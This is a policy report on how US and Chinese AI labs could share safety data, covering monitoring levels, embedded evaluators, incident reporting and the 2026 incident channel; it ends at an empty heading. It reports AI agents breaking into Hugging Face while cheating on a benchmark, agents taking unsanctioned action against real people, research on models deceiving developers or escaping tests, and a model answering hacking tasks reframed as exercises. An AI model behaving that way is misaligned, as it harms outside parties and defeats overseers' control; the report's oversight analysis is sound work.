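# Sharing data and coordinating the monitoring of leading AI labs in the United States and China

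## What could be shared between labs, and what could be monitored

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems. For several years, researchers and former officials have argued that the two sides should tell each other when a system does something dangerous, compare their safety tests, and perhaps let outsiders check how each side trains its models. The governments have taken some small steps. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) recounts that both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI risks, and that their officials held talks in Geneva. In September 2026 they agreed to keep talking, with an American proposal for incident alerts under consideration. But private companies hold most of the information that matters, and it is not obvious what a company could safely show a rival,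 or how the rival could tell whether it was accurate.

### The labs and the vocabulary

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind best fit this definition, though Meta and xAI also train large models. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* divides the Chinese field into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, and TikTok's owner ByteDance) and a handful of startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, which now goes by Z.ai. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is also a startup. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. An agreement would therefore need only three signatures to cover most of the American frontier, but its list of Chinese signatories might be out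 of date within a year.

Researchers measure training compute, the computing work used to train a model, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about eleven times as much, 6.6 × 10²⁵, to train GPT-5, though it marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

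A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The American labs keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an interface they control. Most of the Chinese companies publish theirs, so anyone can download, run and test these "open-weight" models. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can block users or withdraw the model, but it cannot see or withdraw copies of an open-weight model running on other people's machines.

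An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside its authorised limits. The best-known incident so far happened in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

Monitoring is repeated or continuous observation of a lab's work by someone outside it. Verification is checking that a party does what it has promised, without relying on its word. A government could monitor a lab that has promised nothing, and a single well-chosen inspection might verify a promise without any monitoring.

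### How far apart the labs are

Analysts usually state the gap between American and Chinese models in months. A six-month lag means that the best model on one side now scores about as well as the best model on the other side did six months ago. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Its data stop at about the end of 2025.

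Epoch's more recent figure, from May 2026, is that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones since January. The gap between open and closed models is a proxy for the gap between the two countries only because the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. In one week of April 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. The uncertainty ranges around the two scores overlap, so a difference of a month or two between estimates should not carry much weight.

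Published tests may also make the trailing lab look closer to the leader than it is. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hints at the same thing. Z.ai's model scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. It trailed by 12 points on a public software benchmark, and by 19 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself and does not publish. These tests measure different skills, so the pattern proves little, but a lab cannot tune its model to questions it has never seen.

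A narrower and more careful estimate covers hacking skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two Chinese open-weight models through its own cyber evaluations for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched American models from February 2026 on 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, it got about as far as a model from November 2025. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

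That result has substantial limits, most of which AISI states. The tests cover only cyber skills. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they probably look slightly weaker than they are. It has only a small set of the long exercises, and the networks in them have no active defenders. The comparison also uses American models from before April 2026. That month, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI does not claim that open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

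Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much the choice of test can matter. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its case partly on a ranking in which K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described K3 as well short of the frontier. K3 reached step 17 of the simulated break-in on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 tasks that asked for a working attack on browser software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so about 20 times. Both accounts can be true because building web pages and breaking into networks are different skills.

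Estimates from the autumn differ on whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result that puts the newest Z.ai model 6 to 7 months behind on cyber. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks the overall lag could grow to nine months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the difference in performance has narrowed to around 3 percent, a record low. Converting that figure into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising, and on a test where every model does well, 3 percent may correspond to a long delay. A lag of four to nine months, depending on the skill, seems the fairest estimate.

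### Why share, and why refuse

One reason to share is that harm from AI can cross borders. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) relays the argument that a cyberattack which shut down much of China's manufacturing would hurt the world economy about as badly as the COVID pandemic did. An open-weight model with weak safeguards is also a problem for every country with an internet connection. Another reason is that a lab that believes its rival skips safety tests has a reason to skip its own, and evidence that the rival does test might reduce that pressure. Neither reason depends on the two countries being friendly, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that an alert system needs only an admission of shared vulnerabilities. The two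 countries' official papers leave some room for such cooperation. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents, collected in April 2024, and found overlapping concern about unreliable systems and opaque algorithms.

Opponents fear for their secrets and their lead, and there is some evidence to support their concern. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China, now 6 to 7 months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American labs closely. By that estimate, what Chinese labs learn from the leader saves them about seven months. Some of it comes through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The rest comes from efficiency techniques that American labs have already proved, blog posts, conversations at parties, and espionage. An inspector's report could become another source. David Sacks,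 formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has said of the American lead that "every month counts", and someone who believes that will not give up even a few weeks of it for reassurance.

China has other reasons to be reluctant. Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up, and it might well see a US-designed inspection regime as one of them. A lab that had trained on smuggled American chips would also oppose a chip count, because it could reveal them.

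### Five levels of openness

"Sharing data" can mean anything from a phone call to having staff permanently based in a competitor's building. The table lists five levels, from the lightest commitment to the heaviest.

| Level | What the lab hands over | Who receives it | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice of incidents | The fact that something happened, when, what the system did, and whether it is under control | A contact point in the other government; sometimes other labs or the public | Roughly what an unreleased system can do, and where its owner's defences failed |
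| 2. Exchange of test methods and safety findings | Test designs, scoring rules, results of safety experiments | Researchers at other labs or at state institutes | How to pass the test, and which weaknesses to look for in other models |
| 3. Tests of finished models by outsiders | Access through an interface, or the weights themselves | A state institute or an independent testing group; anyone at all if the weights are public | The model's strengths and weak spots; with enough answers, material for distillation; with the weights, the model itself |
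| 4. Evaluators inside a lab during training | Employee-level access to unfinished models, internal records and staff | A few named people from an outside body | Training methods, failed experiments, plans and release dates, if an evaluator leaks |
| 5. Continuous checks on training runs | Readings or records of how much compute is running, where and for how long | An inspectorate, or a device that both sides trust | The size and timing of training runs and the location of data centres; under a well-designed check, perhaps only a yes or no |

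Level 1 requires the least, but it still takes preparation. Sun lists designated contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. Without agreed classes, each side would decide for itself what counts as serious and would be tempted to leave out embarrassing cases. Notices can also be public. For example, AISI has published a report on an incident in its own cyber testing, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

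MacCarthy and Schonander propose a level 2 exchange on how best to red-team models (attack them on purpose to find faults) to see whether they will help with biological or chemical weapons. But a test loses value as more people see it, because a lab can train its model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the score much less meaningful. CAISI keeps several of its tests private. Two institutes could avoid the problem by sharing a test's design but writing separate questions.

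At level 3, the two countries differ greatly in how much help they need from each other's labs. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without any help from Z.ai, by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running the model on its own cloud servers. For the American models in the same report, it used versions that the public cannot get, with some of the safeguards switched off. To test those models equally well, a Chinese institute would need the same help from the American companies, and a customer account would not be enough.

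Each level commits a lab to more than the one before, but a higher level does not always expose more of the lab's information. The embedded evaluator at level 4, an outside tester with employee-level access, learns a great deal that has nothing to do with safety. The checks at level 5 are more intrusive in that they run continuously, but an instrument could in principle record only one narrow fact, such as whether a training run has passed an agreed size. It is unclear whether anyone can build such an instrument and persuade a suspicious government to trust it.

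### Three kinds of information

Arguments about sharing often go wrong because people use "safety information" to mean three things that carry different risks. The first is how capable a lab is, including what its best model can do and how soon the next one will arrive. The second is how the lab makes its models safe, which covers training them to refuse dangerous requests, the filters around them, and the tests its staff run before release. The third is whether the lab keeps its promises.

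CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers the first of these well and part of the second. It finds that the model's overall ability matches that of an American model from December 2025. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in any of ten tasks that presented the same kind of work as a technical exercise. The refusal results show how well the safeguards held against prompts alone, but not how Z.ai built them, which another lab would need to know to copy or improve them.

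Secrecy matters differently for capability results, safety methods and compliance information. Competitors can use capability results to judge how hard to push and where they are behind, so labs have a commercial reason to guard them until release day. Every lab gains if its rivals' models behave safely, which is a reason to share safety methods. But a precise account of how a filter works also helps people trying to get past it, and some methods for making a model follow instructions also make it more useful to customers. A compliance question, such as whether a company tested a model before release as it said it would, can have a yes-or-no answer that gives away almost nothing about how the model works. But an outsider who wants to confirm a yes may have to look at records full of capability results and safety methods.

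Zhipu, for example, signed the safety pledges that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Two years later, under its new name, it published the weights of GLM-5.2 for anyone to examine. A tester can study that model for months and learn a good deal about what it can do, but the weights don't show which checks the company ran before release, who saw the results, or whether anyone had the power to delay the launch.

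## What outsiders can already see inside labs in each country

Neither the US nor the Chinese government knows everything that happens inside its country's labs, which limits what each can share with the other. The US federal government depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer, though some states have begun to require reports. Chinese regulators can inspect a great deal, but mainly at companies that offer AI services to the public, so they may not see a model that only its developers use.

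### Promises to Washington, duties to the states

The federal government has had early access to some models since August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic agree to share their models* reports that the institute would receive each company's "major new models" before and after release, and would suggest safety improvements in return. The memoranda are not binding, and they cover access to models but not to the records of how a company trained them. Still, CAISI gets versions that ordinary customers can't, as it did for its comparison with GLM-5.2.

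In 2026, the president issued an executive order creating another voluntary arrangement, which provides for 30 days of government oversight before a model's release. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* traces the order to Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April and considered too dangerous for public release because of its hacking skills. In this account, officials who had opposed regulation began to reconsider because of Mythos.

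Oversight that starts a month before release can miss earlier incidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes them as trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. A federal tester waiting for the finished model would learn of such an incident only if the company mentioned it. The Federal Trade Commission, which can demand documents from companies, has since opened an industry-wide probe of AI labs, but the probe does not create an ongoing duty to report.

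The standing duties come from state law. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names three measures: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. As signed in 2025, SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Since January 2026, they have had to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in models they use only internally. Unusually, this duty starts before a model is released.

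The law defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts only if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it would probably have depended on how a lawyer read the deception clause.

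The compute threshold is also high. The law covers any developer that has trained a model above it. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about a third below the threshold, and its figures put Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at about one-seventeenth of it. If Moonshot hasn't trained a much larger model, the law doesn't cover the company, even when Californians use its models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) reports that developers had to register from November 2026. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California.

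These reports go to state offices. California may forward them to the federal government but is not required to, so the federal officials who would talk to Beijing could be among the last to learn of them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

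Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the text, which calls for monitoring "during training and deployment", so monitoring should begin long before release.

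Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the companies need not use a common testing method. A more basic problem for exchanging information with China is that the reports stop at the company's board, and none of the four layers gives a federal official anything to read. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

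### China's rules start with the service

Chinese law gives the state more power to see inside labs, at least on paper. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained the rules to The Indian Express. Most duties depend on whether a company provides a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. If it does, it may have to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. After launch, it must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material.

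China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, the main binding text, also cover how a provider handles and annotates its training data, and they let regulators inspect that data and the algorithms. The memoranda, the executive order and the accord give no US federal official a comparable right.

It is less clear what the inspectors look for. Another ChinaFile contributor describes China's internet rules, including those on generative AI, as focused on controlling the information environment and regulating the market. An inspector who checks a chatbot's training data for forbidden political material may learn nothing about whether the model can write a cyberattack on a power grid. Officials seem to have the power to ask about such capabilities, but it is unclear from Zhao's account how often they use it.

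Zhao also sees a gap around open-weight models, because publishing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. That gap could be large in China, where the leading labs mostly publish their weights. Several of those labs also run public chatbots, so the rules apply to the companies even where it is unclear whether they cover the published weights. The rules would be harder to apply to a lab that trained a powerful model and kept it for its own researchers.

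China's general cybersecurity rules require network operators to report serious breaches to the authorities. The rules would presumably cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but they might not cover a model that deceived its testers without damaging any network. Zhao describes no separate duty to report dangerous behaviour by a model.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, issued by the standards committee TC260, covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers validate safety during training, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

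Guidance can still matter in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the framework's previous version drew on the country's most influential government-adjacent technical organisations and on companies including Alibaba and Huawei, and suggested that it might form the basis of later policy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the cyberspace regulator uses TC260's annual updates to keep its influence while avoiding new binding law. So a large Chinese lab probably treats the framework as a sign of what its regulator may later require. TC260 has also published a practice guide on using AI agents securely and a draft guide on developing them, neither of which is mandatory.

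The Chinese government also tests models itself. CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, runs safety evaluations and has published a full set of security results for coding models, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. This gives Beijing some knowledge of what its companies' models do, independent of the companies' filings.

Employees might one day be another source of information. A draft AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require companies to set up whistleblower systems, and would penalize retaliation against someone who reports a safety concern with a fine of at least twelve months' wages. A ChinaFile contributor thinks it is uncertain whether the draft will become law, though an earlier scholars' draft resembled the data protection law that China adopted in 2021.

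### The embedded evaluator

An inspector who arrives before launch sees what the company has prepared, and an incident report covers only the event that prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed that each frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. This was the first step in his proposal for AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. Later steps would be common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible.

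The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the safety of both training methods and finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". His precedent is banking, where some regulators place supervisors among a bank's own staff. The comparison is imperfect because a bank supervisor works for the state and has legal authority, while an embedded evaluator has only the contract the lab agreed to.

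Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, set out no specific policy. The accord their companies signed two weeks later calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but does not specify employee-level access.

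#### Anthropic

Anthropic's most advanced arrangement is with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that, apart from those exceptions, Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

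Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed. Readers therefore at least know where information is missing and can learn whether METR objects. Outside pressure may have influenced these terms, since Reuters had reported that same week that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

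Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. It also reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. That seems a reasonable minimum, and Accenture does not meet it because of the joint business group.

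METR's study of how fast Anthropic is progressing, published on 5 November, illustrates what deep access can produce. Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models and interview its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. He also accepts that Anthropic "redacted a lot". It withheld exactly what was driving the speed-up, because that was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. A Chinese official reading the report would learn that Anthropic is accelerating but not how.

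#### OpenAI

OpenAI's version is weaker. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside groups for a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. He often criticizes the labs, but the terms he quotes come from OpenAI and the evaluators.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR's first assessment covers one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own safety tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices,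 which was the first task on Amodei's list.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They may have a grievance, but the published terms do let OpenAI control which questions the evaluators ask.

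METR has broad access at one American lab and narrow access at another because each company wrote its own terms. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes to require embedded evaluators by law, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei treats these principles as a minimum and opposes a broad override of other AI rules. Until such a law passes, even an evaluator with broad access has no general duty to brief the federal government. The US and Chinese governments can both read METR's public reports as soon as they are published.

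#### Why China has no equivalent

No Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator this role. Zhao attributes the difference to who gets access and when. In China the regulator inspects the company, and its authority to do so comes from the company offering a service to the public. The embedded evaluator is independent of both the company and the state, and starts work while the model is still in training. Framework 3.0 recommends safety checks at that stage, but it cannot give an outsider an enforceable right of access.

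American law does not create a role for outside evaluators either, but American labs, unlike Chinese ones, have let some in voluntarily. A Chinese lab could perhaps do the same, though it would need an evaluator whom foreigners regard as independent of the state. An organisation like CAICT, which sits under a ministry, would struggle to persuade the US government that it is independent.

### How the essay reads in Beijing

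Amodei's essay was an awkward way to present an idea that China would eventually have to accept. He writes that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and he asks Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asks Washington for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, which Beijing could see as a request to agree to stay in second place.

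The reaction was hostile. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Trump objected for the opposite reason, describing efforts to slow AI as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

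Zhao thinks the ministry was responding to the essay's framing, not taking a position on any particular mechanism. Beijing might therefore still be open to embedded evaluators, which don't require a chip ban. But he also expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of any safety proposal meant to preserve American leadership, and Amodei's November essay again combines coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls". Chinese labs would probably be more likely to accept evaluators if Americans proposed them separately from export controls, and through someone other than the head of a competing lab.

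### What each government could say today

The table shows what officials could find out under the rules and promises in place in December 2026. It does not cover whether either government would want to share that information or be legally allowed to.

| Subject | What Washington could tell Beijing | What Beijing could tell Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of a released model | A good deal, from CAISI's tests | A good deal, from filings and state testing, though Washington can already test open-weight models itself |
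| Abilities of an unreleased model | What the company volunteers before launch, and nothing if it declines | What a provider submits before launching a public service, but little about a model kept for internal use |
| Training data and algorithms | Very little, because the federal agreements cover access to models | Potentially a lot, because regulators may inspect both |
| An incident that harms outsiders | What the company publishes, or reports to a state that passes it on | What network operators report under cybersecurity rules |
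| Dangerous behaviour that stays inside the lab | Only cases the company discloses or an evaluator publishes, plus any that meet California's narrow definition and reach federal officials | Only what the company volunteers or an inspector happens to find |
| Whether a lab keeps its safety promises | METR's published findings on Anthropic, with redactions, but no equivalent check at OpenAI | Whether a company has met its legal duties, but no independent check on its voluntary promises |

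## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. This is the lightest of the five levels of openness. As far as is publicly known, by early December they had not defined an incident or named the officials who would send and receive warnings.

### Geneva and the two-year gap

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start an official AI dialogue. According to Fudan University, the two sides held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship,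 as climate talks had once done, while Washington wanted a specialised forum on risk.

Later in 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when President Trump took office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed, and notes that the State Department post that helped lead it also disappeared. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks while incidents became more common.

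### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to say the leaders had agreed on AI talks, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May. The ministry's short statement, carried in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no date or agenda for the talks.

On 20 September, three days before Xi arrived in the United States, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade, with one sentence on AI at the end. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel.

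Security officials and diplomats had led the talks in Geneva, but economic officials led those in New York. Bessent and He already had a working relationship from the trade talks, which probably made agreement easier. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt talks about AI incidents. The channel could also lapse, as the last one did, if it depends on Bessent staying in his job.

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. The table compares the AI clauses in the two accounts, using the American wording quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

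| Clause | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
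| The channel | The two countries "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | The two countries "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |

The clauses are so similar that officials must have worked from a shared draft. Both sides promise to create the channel, and neither says it is already running. They differ on whether the dialogue exists yet, and so do journalists. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the first dialogue had just taken place, while Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* put the inaugural talks in November.

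The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but kept writing "artificial intelligence". Trump uses his term for all AI, so the difference is mostly cosmetic, but AI researchers normally reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. The final text should therefore define it. Otherwise, an official could argue that a break-in by today's AI agents is not a "super intelligence" incident.

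The AI clause is the seventh of eight points in the Chinese list, after drug enforcement and before the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. A separate paragraph commits the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The military channel would be separate from the AI channel and staffed by different people, though an AI incident could easily involve both.

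### Shenzhen and after

The next meeting was the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Earlier that month Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Such an exchange would go well beyond an incident channel, since it would cover test methods as well as incidents. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reported that the leaders would also work out the details of the channel in Shenzhen.

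Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described the result as "minimum guardrails", and Trump told reporters in Washington the next day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them, or how they would apply. The phrase could mean a binding limit or simply further talks, and Trump's record makes further talks seem more likely.

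The military understanding is more specific. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that both presidents agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But the US-funded broadcaster VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included this. China's Foreign Ministry published an account of the meeting which, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, called for keeping AI under human control but did not mention any limits on military systems.

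Bessent's version is broader than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much less firmly established because it rests on one official's description in a television interview. Even if he described it accurately, it is unclear how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might be allowed to approve a whole operation once, or might have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

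On 3 December the White House met the companies that signed its September accord and set dates for their internal controls. By 31 December each company is to have its internal team and external auditor in place, and to announce how it will keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports a further deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. These controls could help a lab notice an incident, but the published milestones do not require it to report the incident to the government.

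Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*, so they will have to divide their attention between the truce and the incident channel.

### What the two sides have not settled

The September texts leave at least five practical questions open.

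- **What counts as an incident.** Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. An agent that broke in and left without doing damage would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's.
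- **Who answers.** Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident touching nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.
- **How fast.** The published clauses contain no deadline. An American official could not promise Beijing an answer within hours on the strength of current domestic law, because the state deadlines for most incidents run to days.
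- **What the sender discloses.** The receiving government needs enough detail to protect its own networks, but the same detail may reveal what an unreleased model can do. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, provided that it protects sensitive information well.
- **Whether the labs take part.** Only the governments have agreed to anything. Triolo says that both would first need domestic systems that oblige major AI companies to report serious incidents.

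The lack of any requirement for labs to report incidents seems the most serious of these gaps. The governments could appoint contact officers in a week, but the officers could not pass on incidents that their own country's labs had not reported to them.

### A standing dialogue

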